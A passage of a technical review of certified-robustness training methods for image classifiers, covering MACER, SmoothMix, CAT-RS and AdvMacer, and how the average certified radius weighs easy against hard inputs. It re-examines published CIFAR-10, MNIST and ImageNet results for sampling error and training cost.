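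Sun and colleagues report two average certified radii for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5. Their main comparison has 0.562, but the table in which they test the components of their method has 0.525, with exactly the same accuracies as the older single-copy network. Gains over Gaussian training calculated from that table are therefore too large by 0.037.

### What the settings trade away

The weight of the hinge has the clearest effect. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 with 16 copies, with certified accuracy in percent:

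| λ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 44 | 21 | 6 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 68 | 52 | 33 | 15 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 36 | 18 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66 | 53 | 37 | 19 | 0.726 |
| 8 | 62 | 50 | 37 | 21 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60 | 51 | 36 | 21 | 0.711 |

Up to λ = 2, the radius term hardly lowers plain accuracy, and the λ = 2 network is better than the λ = 0 network at every radius. This is the best evidence in the paper that the radius term is useful, because it doesn't depend on accepting ACR as a metric. Zhai and colleagues chose λ = 4, which has the highest ACR. Raising λ from 2 to 4 raises ACR by 0.017 and lowers plain accuracy by four points. Beyond 4, accuracy keeps falling and ACR doesn't improve. The tradeoff is milder at σ = 0.25, where raising λ from 0 to 16 lowers plain accuracy from 82% to 78% and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32% to 46%.

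The hinge's target γ works in a similar way. With γ = 2 at σ = 0.25, the hinge stops pushing a radius up once it reaches 0.25. Plain accuracy is then 82%, but ACR is only 0.455, which is worse than with no hinge. Zhai and colleagues describe a small γ as truncating the large radii. ACR peaks at 0.556 with γ = 8. At γ = 16, ACR falls to 0.534 and plain accuracy is down to 75%. At σ = 0.5, raising γ over the same range lowers plain accuracy from 70% to 57%.

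The softmax sharpness β matters less than the derivation might suggest. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, ACR is nearly flat between β = 2 and β = 32, ranging from 0.534 to 0.556 for σ = 0.25 and from 0.703 to 0.719 for σ = 0.5. At the same two noise levels, it is lower at both ends of the tested range, at 0.513 and 0.696 for β = 1 and 0.517 and 0.579 for β = 64. They nonetheless concluded that a larger β gives better results.

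These test-set figures appear to come from single training runs, and the final settings are, with small exceptions, the ones that scored highest on the test set. Some of MACER's published ACR is therefore probably luck. The results at σ = 0.5 suggest how erratic single runs can be, with an ACR of 0.712 at γ = 12, 0.634 at γ = 14 and 0.695 at γ = 16.

### Training time

Zhai and colleagues presented speed as a main advantage of skipping the adversarial search. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, using one P100 graphics card, they measured:

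| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 31 | 150 | 1.3 | 0.416 |
| SmoothAdv | 1,990 | 150 | 82.9 | 0.538 |
| MACER | 504 | 440 | 61.6 | 0.556 |
| MACER, short run | 504 | 150 | 21.0 | 0.531 |

An epoch of MACER takes 16 times as long as an epoch of Gaussian training. MACER uses 16 noisy copies of each input, so the hinge itself adds almost no time. If training time scales with the number of copies, Gaussian training with four copies should take about five hours. The short run of MACER would then take four times as long as this stronger baseline, for a gain of about 0.045 in ACR.

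On ImageNet, with only two copies per input, MACER took 118 hours on four cards, against 193 for SmoothAdv and 54 for Gaussian training.

MACER's speed advantage over SmoothAdv depends on which SmoothAdv variant is trained. The variant in the table used eight noisy copies and ten attack steps per input. Zhai and colleagues list the same 82.9 hours for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5, but the variant they compared at that noise level used two copies. Nearly all of the training time goes to passes through the network, so that variant should have taken about a quarter as long, or about 21 hours. MACER's short run took about the same time and reached an ACR of 0.712, against 0.709 for SmoothAdv. The two methods therefore look about equal in training time and ACR at σ = 0.5.

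### Later measurements

Two later groups measured MACER on CIFAR-10 again, with the same network architecture and the usual certification settings, and both got lower figures:

| σ | MACER: Zhai and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Lead over Gaussian: Zhai and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.140 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
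| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.235 | 0.166 | 0.118 |
| 1.0 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.334 | 0.233 | 0.226 |

Training length is the most obvious explanation for the lower ACRs. Both later groups describe a standard CIFAR-10 schedule of 150 epochs, and the original short run also scored 0.531 at σ = 0.25. But neither group states that its MACER networks followed this schedule, and both reused released networks where they could. At σ = 0.5 the short run scored 0.712, so training length would explain less than half of the drop to 0.691 or 0.680. The rest may come from luck in the original choice of settings or from differences between the sets of test images.

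The lead over Gaussian training also shrank because the baseline improved. At σ = 0.25, the lead in Sun and colleagues' results is less than a third of the original, and most of the reduction comes from their four-copy baseline.

MACER's accuracy also compares less favourably with the stronger baseline than with the original single-copy one. In the original comparison at σ = 0.25, MACER beat Gaussian training at every radius, and its plain accuracy was 81% against 75%. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, Gaussian training has the higher plain accuracy, 81.3% to 78.7%, and MACER is ahead only from radius 0.25 on. At σ = 1.0, Gaussian training's lead in plain accuracy grew from two points in the original comparison to twelve (51.5% to 39.5%). MACER is also behind at radius 0.5 and is ahead only by radius 0.75.

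On MNIST, a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits, a stronger Gaussian baseline outperformed MACER at σ = 1.0. Zhai and colleagues had reported an ACR of 1.520 for MACER and 1.417 for Gaussian training. Jeong and Shin trained each method five times and got average ACRs of 1.595 for MACER and 1.618 for Gaussian training. They had to lower λ from 16 to 6 for MACER to train successfully at this noise level, and Jeong and colleagues later did the same. MACER kept a small lead at the two lower noise levels.

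Neither Sun and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues include MACER in their ImageNet comparisons. Their work therefore doesn't check MACER's reported results on ImageNet, which include a plain accuracy seven points higher than that of Gaussian training at σ = 0.5.

### Could the lead over SmoothAdv be sampling error?

ACR depends on which test images are certified. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a lot of computation, and Zhai and colleagues do not state how many they used, but their figures suggest it was a subset. They list a plain accuracy of 75% for the Gaussian-trained network that Cohen and colleagues released for σ = 0.25, while Cohen and colleagues had reported 77% and Jeong and colleagues got 76.6%. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, certification is almost deterministic, so the accuracy of the same network on the same images should not vary by more than a percentage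 point. An error of about two points is normal for a random sample of 500 images.

The later measurements probably used more images. Jeong and colleagues define ACR over the test set and mention smaller samples only for ImageNet (500 images), their ablations (1,000) and corrupted images. Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies averaged over three runs of their own method, and one average is 48.15%. If each run had used 1,000 images, its accuracy would be a multiple of 0.1 percentage points. Three such accuracies cannot average 48.15%, so Sun and colleagues must have used more images.

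The spread of certified radii across images can be estimated from the published accuracy curves. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.4 at σ = 0.25, 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.5, and 1.1 at 1.0. If MACER and SmoothAdv face the same images, some of the luck cancels, because an image that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between their radii, the standard error of the difference in ACR is roughly:

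| σ | MACER's lead over SmoothAdv | Standard error, 500 images | Standard error, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The lead of 0.018 at σ = 0.25 is about 1.6 standard errors on 500 images, which is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.9 would raise this to a little over two standard errors. The lead at σ = 1.0 is indistinguishable from zero either way. On the full test set, the 0.018 lead would be well outside sampling error.

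Comparisons between papers are even riskier, because the papers may use different images, and then sampling error doesn't cancel. For Gaussian training at σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin list an ACR of 0.542. The ten certified accuracies beside it are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 images. Jeong and colleagues list 0.511, probably for the same released network. The difference of 0.031 is larger than any of MACER's leads over SmoothAdv.

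Sampling error also doesn't include the variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues found that the ACR of their own method on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 over three runs. Jeong and Shin found standard deviations of up to 0.007 over five runs of MACER on MNIST. If MACER's ACR varies as much on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, a lead of 0.018 between single runs would be less certain than the sampling error on the full test set alone suggests.

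Later measurements of average certified radius don't support MACER's lead over SmoothAdv. At σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv scores 0.544, while MACER scores 0.531 in Jeong and colleagues' tests and 0.529 in Sun and colleagues'. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv scores 0.790, while MACER scores 0.744 and 0.760, respectively. At σ = 0.5, where SmoothAdv scores 0.684, the two groups disagree about which method is better, but the difference is below 0.01 in both sets of tests.

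## Later objectives based on confidence, adversarial search and attribution

Methods published after MACER reached higher ACRs without putting the radius formula in the loss. At a fixed noise level, the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the input only through p_A and increases with it, so a training method can enlarge the radius by raising p_A in any way. Ordinary networks lack this link between confidence and robustness, as Jeong and colleagues point out, so they can be very confident about an image and still be easy to fool.

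The link also means that robustness takes little compute to estimate during training. The base classifier can label a few noisy copies of each image, and the fraction it gets right is a rough estimate of p_A, and hence of the smoothed classifier's radius. Estimating the robustness of an ordinary network would require searching for the nearest adversarial perturbation of each image.

The radius formula gives much more weight to gains in p_A near 1, but a loss on confidence could weight all gains equally or give more weight to those near one half. CAT-RS, the confidence-based method with the highest ACRs in these comparisons, still focuses mostly on inputs that the network already classifies confidently.

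### SmoothMix

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, began with the surroundings of an input. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.5, searched for adversarial points within various distances of the test images, and averaged the smoothed classifier's confidence at those points (in percent):

| Search distance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 66.4 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
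| Strongest wrong label | 24.2 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 78.5 | 82.0 |

At distance 5, the classifier is more confident in a wrong label than it was in the correct label on the original images. Some images at this distance look like another class. Others have only lost the features of the original class, which doesn't justify confidence in a different one.

A point that the smoothed classifier confidently mislabels limits the certified radius of nearby images. Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because a point in both would need two predictions, so the radii of the two balls add up to at most the distance between their centers. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 an adversarial point lies 2.0 away from an image and gets a wrong label on 97.7% of its noisy copies. Its certified radius is 1.0, so the image's cannot exceed 1.0. If the confidence at the adversarial point fell to one half, this limit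 would rise to 2.0.

SmoothMix lowers this confidence in four steps:

1. Average the softmax outputs over m noisy copies of the input x. Call the average F̂(x).
2. Move x by a step of fixed length α in the direction that most reduces the correct label's average probability. Repeat this T times to reach a point x̃.
3. Draw a mixing ratio w at random between 0 and ½, and form a mixed input and a mixed target, where C is the number of labels:

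 x_mix = (1 − w) · x + w · x̃

 y_mix = (1 − w) · F̂(x) + w · (1/C, …, 1/C)

4. Change the weights to reduce L = L_nat + η · L_mix. L_nat is the Gaussian training loss on x, and L_mix is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs on noisy copies of x_mix and the target y_mix.

If there are ten labels, the correct label has an average probability of 0.9, and w = 0.4, then the correct label's target probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The target becomes less certain as the mixed input moves away from x. The ratio stops at ½ because x̃ sometimes still looks like its original class, and a uniform target there could do harm.

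SmoothAdv keeps the original label at the adversarial point, so it has to stay close to the input x, whereas SmoothMix replaces the label and can search further away. In all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings, the total length of the search path, α · T, is 8σ. If the path is straight, its halfway point is 4σ from x, which is also MACER's target radius. Up to that point, the training target still gives the highest probability to the label the network currently predicts at x. Like MACER, SmoothMix therefore trains the network towards a prediction that holds out to about 4σ, but it does so by shaping the confidence along the path.

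Jeong, Park and colleagues also offer a variant that uses the first point on the search path in place of x, with the correct label unchanged. This is a cheap form of SmoothAdv, since the search has already computed the point. They got these ACRs on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | MACER | Consistency | SmoothMix | SmoothMix with one-step adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.552 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
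| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| 1.0 | 0.542 | 0.660 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.773 |

Without the one-step adversary, SmoothMix matches Consistency at σ = 0.25 and trails it at the two higher noise levels. It leads there only with the adversary, which also lowers plain accuracy from 65.0% to 61.8% at σ = 0.5. Its lead over SmoothAdv at σ = 1.0 comes from a weak baseline, a SmoothAdv network trained against perturbations of size 1.0. The SmoothAdv network in the CAT-RS paper was trained against size 2.0 and has an ACR of 0.790, higher than SmoothMix's 0.773. On ImageNet, SmoothMix had a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5 (0.846 against 0.825) and σ = 1.0 (1.047 against 1.040), but with only 500 test images, neither gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

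Experiments on MNIST at σ = 1.0 give better evidence that the mixing term itself raises ACR. Gaussian training has an ACR of 1.620, while SmoothMix with η = 1 reaches 1.744 with a single noisy copy per input, so extra copies cannot explain this gain. Four copies raise ACR to 1.789. Distant points also contribute, since ACR falls to 1.723 when the search must stay within a distance of 2.

Increasing the weight of the mixing term from 1 to 5 raised ACR further, from 1.788 to 1.820, but lowered certified accuracy at every listed radius up to 1.5, for example from 80.6% to 77.9% at radius 1.0. The gain in ACR comes from the largest radii, where certified accuracy rose, for example from 23.9% to 28.9% at radius 2.5.

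Jeong, Park and colleagues noticed a related weakness of ACR in their own results. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, SmoothMix and Consistency have nearly the same ACR and the same certified accuracy at radius 0.75, but SmoothMix has higher plain accuracy (77.1% versus 75.8%). They explained that newly correct inputs usually have radii close to zero and so add little to the average. They therefore argued that certified accuracy can complement ACR, and kept ACR as a main metric.

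### CAT-RS: which noisy copies to train on

Gaussian training treats all noisy copies of an input alike, which Jeong and colleagues argue is wrong when p_A is low or close to 1. When p_A is low, some noisy copies may be impossible to recognize, and a network that has to label them correctly can only memorize the noise, so their method, CAT-RS, drops difficult copies. When p_A is close to 1, the network gets nearly every random copy right and training rarely includes the few it would get wrong, so CAT-RS searches for difficult copies.

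Their procedure handles each training input x with correct label y as follows:

1. Draw M noisy copies, normally four, and let p̂ be the share that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw a random number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. If K is 0, use 1 instead.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on each copy and sort the results. Add up the K smallest and divide by M. This is the low-confidence loss, L_low.
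4. For each copy, search for a small change to the noise, of length at most ε = 1.0, that makes the network's output differ most from a reference label distribution ŷ. The largest difference over all M copies is the worst-case loss, L_high.
5. Minimize L_low + λ · L_high if K = M, and L_low alone otherwise.

The difference in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference ŷ comes from a second network, which Jeong and colleagues train beforehand with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. ŷ is the frequency with which that network assigns each label to noisy copies of x, so it is less certain for ambiguous images.

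The random K in step 2 equals, on average, the number of copies that the network got right. If p_A is already as high as it should be for an input, this is about the number of copies that ought to be correct, and CAT-RS does not train on the rest. But K sometimes exceeds the number of correct copies, and then the loss includes a misclassified copy as well. The minimum of one copy keeps every input in training early on, when the network gets everything wrong. On ImageNet, where guessing among a thousand labels makes p̂ almost zero at first, Jeong and colleagues replace p̂ with the reference probability of the correct label.

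Take an invented low-confidence input whose four copies give the correct label softmax probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. Only the first copy is correct, because on the second a rival label has 0.50. The cross-entropies are 0.51, 0.80, 1.61 and 3.00. Gaussian training would use their average, 1.48, and the worst copy alone accounts for half of it. In CAT-RS, p̂ = ¼, and the number of copies used varies from step to step:

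| Copies used | Probability | L_low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.48 |

Most of the time, the network trains only on the easiest copy, and it almost never trains on the worst one. When it trains only on the easiest copy, the input gets a quarter of its usual weight, because step 3 divides by M instead of K.

Now take a high-confidence input with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. All four copies are correct, so p̂ = 1 and K is certain to be 4. The average cross-entropy is only 0.04, which leaves Gaussian training almost nothing to do. Suppose the search in step 4 lowers the four probabilities to 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and that on the last copy a rival label now has 0.68. If the reference gives the correct label 0.95 and this rival 0.05, the worst-case loss is

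0.95 · log(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.68) = 0.96

With λ = 1, the setting for σ = 0.5, the total loss is 1.0, about 24 times the loss under Gaussian training. But the change to the noise has a length of at most 1.0, while the noise itself typically has a length of about 28. Jeong and colleagues also restore the changed noise to its original mean and standard deviation, so that it still looks like a Gaussian sample.

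SmoothAdv searches for a single perturbation of the input that makes the average prediction over all noisy copies wrong. CAT-RS instead changes the noise in each copy separately and trains on the worst result, so it does not need a soft version of the smoothed classifier.

With only four copies, the estimate p̂ is crude, and the switch between the two cases is gradual. Averaging over both the copies and the draw of K gives the following chance that the worst-case loss applies in any one step:

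| p_A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the worst-case loss | 0.5% | 5% | 17% | 39% | 75% | 97% |

An input with a p_A of 0.9, which has a certified radius of 1.28σ, gets this loss more than four times as often as one that is barely classified correctly.

### What CAT-RS gains, and from which part

In Jeong and colleagues' tests, CAT-RS has the highest ACR on every dataset and at every noise level. On CIFAR-10, it scores 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which is 0.009, 0.020 and 0.025 above the next-best method. Jeong and colleagues report a larger lead at σ = 1.0 because they take SmoothMix's 0.773 as the previous best, although their table lists SmoothAdv at 0.790.

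They also trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and certified 2,000 test images:

| Method | Mean ACR | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.541 | 0.011 |
| MACER | 0.670 | 0.005 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Consistency | 0.717 | 0.003 |
| SmoothMix | 0.736 | 0.006 |
| CAT-RS | 0.753 | 0.003 |

CAT-RS leads SmoothMix by 0.016, about five times the standard error from variation between runs, so the lead is unlikely to be due to luck in training. In these runs, SmoothAdv also leads MACER by 0.031 at this noise level, which settles a question that the single-run comparisons left open. Jeong and colleagues conclude that ACR varies little between runs, which is true of most methods here. But SmoothAdv's standard deviation is almost as large as the gaps between neighbouring methods in the table, so a ranking based on a single SmoothAdv run is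 unreliable.

To find out which parts of the loss matter, they trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, with some parts left out, and certified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is in percent:

| Loss | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2 | 42.9 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 41.9 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| L_high only | 0.685 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 34.8 | 20.7 |
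| Gaussian + L_high on all inputs | 0.694 | 62.4 | 48.1 | 34.4 | 17.6 |
| L_low + L_high on all inputs | 0.706 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| CAT-RS (L_high only if K = M) | 0.710 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 20.6 |

The worst-case loss produces nearly all of the gain. Adding it to Gaussian training without considering confidence raises ACR by 0.171, and the two confidence-aware parts together add another 0.016. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a difference in ACR at this noise level is about 0.015, so the 0.016 gain could be due to chance.

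The same two parts lower plain accuracy by 4.7 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. This is odd, because Jeong and colleagues designed them to protect accuracy on low-confidence inputs. L_low alone raises plain accuracy slightly, but restricting L_high to confident inputs lowers it by two points. The restriction probably hurts because L_high also pulls the network towards the reference labels, which are mostly correct, and inputs that the network gets wrong lose this extra supervision.

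Other settings also trade plain accuracy for ACR. CAT-RS takes the maximum of the worst-case loss over four noisy copies. Averaging the loss instead lowers ACR from 0.710 to 0.694 but gives a plain accuracy of about 61%. With two, four and eight copies, plain accuracy falls from 61.2% to 57.7% and 54.7%, while ACR peaks at four copies. Jeong and colleagues also list an ACR of 0.661 for one copy, but that row is probably a copying error, because its accuracies are exactly those of Gaussian training and correspond to an ACR of about 0.52.

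Since each method has a setting that trades accuracy for robustness, a fairer comparison fixes one and looks at the other. Jeong and colleagues varied these settings on MNIST at σ = 1.0 and concluded that CAT-RS offers the better tradeoff. Their numbers support this only in part:

| Method and setting | r = 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix, η = 2 | 94.9 | 79.6 | 44.4 | 26.6 | 1.810 |
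| CAT-RS, λ = 0.25 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 26.0 | 1.808 |
| SmoothMix, η = 4 | 94.0 | 78.3 | 44.9 | 28.7 | 1.820 |
| CAT-RS, λ = 0.5 | 94.1 | 78.9 | 46.2 | 28.1 | 1.819 |

At equal plain accuracy, the two methods have practically the same ACR. CAT-RS is slightly better at radii 1.0 and 2.0 and slightly worse at 2.5. It gets its highest ACR, 1.831, at λ = 1, where plain accuracy is down to 93.2%.

CAT-RS's results look strongest on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0, the only noise level tested there, its ACR is 1.071, against 1.047 for SmoothMix. Its plain accuracy is 44%, the same as for Gaussian training and four points above SmoothMix and SmoothAdv. It matches or beats Gaussian training at every listed radius, so on these 500 images the higher ACR came with no visible loss of accuracy.

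CAT-RS takes about as long to train as SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10, using one graphics card, CAT-RS took 25 hours, SmoothAdv 23 and Consistency 9. With 16 more hours of training than Consistency, CAT-RS raised ACR at σ = 0.25 from 0.552 to 0.562.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of test images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The certificate doesn't cover this kind of change, which can move an image much further than its certified radius. At σ = 0.25, the averages over all kinds and levels were:

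| Method | ACR | Plain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.343 | 64.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.447 | 63.7 |
| MACER | 0.409 | 68.8 |
| SmoothMix | 0.446 | 67.7 |
| CAT-RS | 0.475 | 70.1 |

CAT-RS had the highest ACR, or tied for it, on all 15 kinds of damage, and the highest accuracy on 11 of them. Jeong and colleagues credit the way it adjusts the loss to each input, since SmoothAdv also searches for adversarial examples but is less accurate than Gaussian training here. They didn't test this explanation by removing parts of the loss. They also used only 100 images for each kind and level of damage. If these were the same 100 images throughout, the 1.3-point accuracy lead over MACER means about one more image classified correctly. On undamaged images, where they used the full test set, MACER is more accurate, with 79.5% against 76.3% for CAT-RS.

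### AdvMacer

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, returned to the radius formula and combined it with adversarial search. Their method, AdvMacer, first runs the search from SmoothAdv to find a point x̂ within a distance ε of the input at which the soft smoothed classifier does worst. It then applies both terms of MACER's loss at x̂ in place of x:

L = −log ẑ_y(x̂) + λ · σ/2 · max(γ − ξ(x̂), 0) · 1[correct at x̂]

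As in MACER, ẑ_y is the correct label's average softmax probability, and ξ is the gap that determines the soft radius. AdvMacer trains for both a correct label and a large radius at x̂, while SmoothAdv trains only for the correct label. The extra term adds almost no computation because it uses only the network's outputs at x̂, which are already available.

If the smoothed prediction is correct everywhere within a distance R̂ of x̂, it is also correct within at least R̂ − ε of x, because that smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The radius at x is usually greater than this bound, since the search moves towards the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and the search heads straight for it, the radius at x is R̂ + ε. Liu and colleagues note that the argument depends on a correct prediction at x̂. If that prediction is wrong, enlarging its radius could shrink the radius at x, so the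 hinge term must be turned off.

Liu and colleagues state that AdvMacer beats SmoothAdv and MACER on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They also claim an ACR up to 124% higher than MACER's for the same training time. The 124% figure comes from CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, where they measured ACR every 25 epochs and plotted the best value so far against hours of training.

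The 124% must refer to a moment early in MACER's training. Published ACRs for fully trained MACER networks at this noise level are between 0.744 and 0.792, and a value 124% higher would be at least 1.67, twice that of CAT-RS. If AdvMacer had reached about 0.8 by that point in training, MACER was still at about 0.36.

MACER's schedule makes such a moment likely, because at σ = 1.0 it starts without the hinge. If Liu and colleagues kept this schedule, the largest gap may come from comparing AdvMacer with a network that had not yet begun to train on the radius. Stopping a long schedule early also understates what MACER can do in a short time. At σ = 0.5, a run that Zhai and colleagues planned to be short came close to their full run. The claim shows that AdvMacer improves quickly at the start, but 124% isn't a fair measure of its advantage over a MACER run planned for the same number of hours.

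### Attribution

Attribution scores measure how much each pixel influences a prediction, often using the gradient of a label's score with respect to that pixel. A training loss could penalize high attribution scores, or attribution to pixels outside the object, so that small changes to the image affect the prediction less. None of the losses that Jeong and colleagues compare uses attribution in this way.

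Such a loss would enlarge the certified radius only if it raised p_A, because the certificate contains no attribution term. High confidence keeps the smoothed classifier's attribution scores small, because the gradient of the smoothed probability has a length of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, which is 0.40/σ at p_A = 0.5 and 0.03/σ at 0.99. But the scores can also be small when confidence is low. A smoothed classifier could have a constant p_A of 0.6 all around an input, which would make every attribution score zero, and the certified radius would be only 0.25σ.

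Certifying the attribution map itself is a separate problem. It requires proving that the explanation, such as the set of most important pixels, stays nearly the same under small perturbations, and this proof does not affect the certified radius of the label.

### How the losses treat different inputs

The losses differ most in what they do with an input at each stage of difficulty:

| Method | Misclassified | Borderline but correct | Nearly certain |
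|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | cross-entropy on every copy | the same, somewhat weaker | almost no gradient |
| SmoothAdv | cross-entropy at an adversarial point | the same | the same, if the search still finds errors |
| MACER | cross-entropy only | cross-entropy and hinge | mostly hinge, until the soft radius reaches about 4σ |
| SmoothMix | Gaussian loss, plus a mixed target based on the wrong prediction | Gaussian loss, plus a mixed target of low confidence | mostly the mixing term, which lowers confidence in nearby wrong labels |
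| CAT-RS | the easiest copies, at reduced weight | some copies, with the worst-case loss on about one step in six | all copies and the worst-case loss |
| AdvMacer | usually cross-entropy at an adversarial point, no hinge | usually the same | cross-entropy and hinge at an adversarial point |

For a misclassified input, CAT-RS and MACER give the hardest copies less influence than Gaussian training does, CAT-RS by design and MACER because it takes the logarithm after averaging. For the invented input with probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, and treating each copy as a choice between the correct label and one rival, the worst copy supplies 35% of the gradient in Gaussian training and 7% in MACER's cross-entropy. SmoothMix has a different drawback, which is that its mixed target can favor a wrong label because it comes from the network's current prediction. If the network gives a wrong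 label 0.6 and the correct one 0.3, the target at w = 0.4 is 0.40 for the wrong label and 0.22 for the correct one. The Gaussian term favors the correct label, but on CIFAR-10 the mixing term has five times its weight.

MACER and AdvMacer treat borderline inputs differently. MACER applies its hinge loss whenever the correct label has the highest average probability. AdvMacer applies its hinge loss only when the prediction at the adversarial point is correct, which is guaranteed only if the certified radius at x exceeds the search distance. With σ = 0.5 and a search distance of 1.0, this requires a p_A above about 0.977. Below this value, an attack can succeed, in which case the hinge loss is zero and AdvMacer trains like SmoothAdv.

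When the classifier is nearly certain about an input, random noise rarely produces an error to learn from, and the methods address this in different ways. MACER relies on the steepness of the radius formula at high confidence, SmoothAdv and CAT-RS search for errors, AdvMacer does both, and SmoothMix targets the wrong labels predicted beyond the decision boundary. These additions account for most of the gain in ACR over Gaussian training. None of the methods adds a term meant to correct wrong predictions.

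## How the average weighs easy and hard inputs

Zhai and colleagues treated the steepness of Φ⁻¹ near 1 as a numerical problem, which their hinge loss solved. Sun and colleagues, in a paper posted in October 2024 and published at ICML 2025, think the same steepness makes ACR a bad metric. They also object that the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the certification budget, and prove that a classifier that ignores its input can reach any ACR. The proof is correct apart from a formula. It has little bearing on the usual benchmarks, but ACR's uneven reward for gains in p_A does matter there.

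### What a gain in p_A is worth

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount, taking the radius from 0 to 0.69σ. Sun and colleagues use this comparison to show how much more weight ACR gives to easy inputs. Out of every thousand noisy copies, classifying nine more correctly on an easy input adds about as much radius as classifying 760 more correctly on a hard one. The first 500 of those 760 add nothing because the radius stays at zero until p_A exceeds 0.5.

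The contrast between easy and hard inputs is greatest at the largest radius that sampling can certify. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the correct label, its certified radius is 3.81σ. If one copy gets a wrong label, the radius is 3.74σ. An input that the smoothed classifier barely gets right would need about 2,900 more correct copies to gain the same 0.07σ.

A model can therefore raise its ACR while getting worse on more inputs than it improves on. Suppose that, at σ = 0.5, further training lowers p_A from 0.6 to below 0.5 on five of 100 test inputs, so the smoothed classifier now misclassifies them. Each loses 0.127 of certified radius, for a total of 0.63. If p_A rises from 0.99 to 0.999 on two other inputs, each gains 0.38, for a total of 0.76. Plain accuracy falls by five points, but ACR rises slightly.

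Ignoring sampling error, the slope of the radius with respect to p_A is zero below 0.5, jumps to σ/φ(0) = σ · √(2π) ≈ 2.5σ at 0.5, and rises from there. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate one part of this argument when they write that the slope is close to 0 as p_A approaches 0.5. Certification by sampling moves the jump to a slightly higher p_A, because with 100,000 copies the lower confidence bound usually exceeds one half only when p_A is above about 0.505. Borderline inputs do contribute to ACR, but at the lowest rate of any correctly classified input. For an input with certified radius R, the slope is exp(R²/2σ²) times the slope at one half. This factor is 7 at a radius of 2σ, 90 at 3σ and about 1,400 at the ceiling, so the claim that easy inputs can count more than 1,000 times as much is right for the extreme case.

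The slope is also the exact weight that ACR gives to each level of p_A. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, write the average radius as an integral of the radius over the distribution of p_A. Another way to write it starts from the area under the certified accuracy curve and substitutes r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p):

ACR = ∫ P(p_A ≥ p) · σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) dp, for p from 0.5 to 1

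P(p_A ≥ p) is the share of test inputs whose p_A is at least p. The next table splits this integral into three ranges for the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 network with an ACR of 0.562 at σ = 0.5. The contributions are estimates based on the network's published certified accuracies, and the maximum assumes 100,000 copies.

| Range of p_A | Share of the interval from 0.5 to 1 | Maximum contribution to ACR | Gaussian training | Still to gain |
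|---|---|---|---|---|
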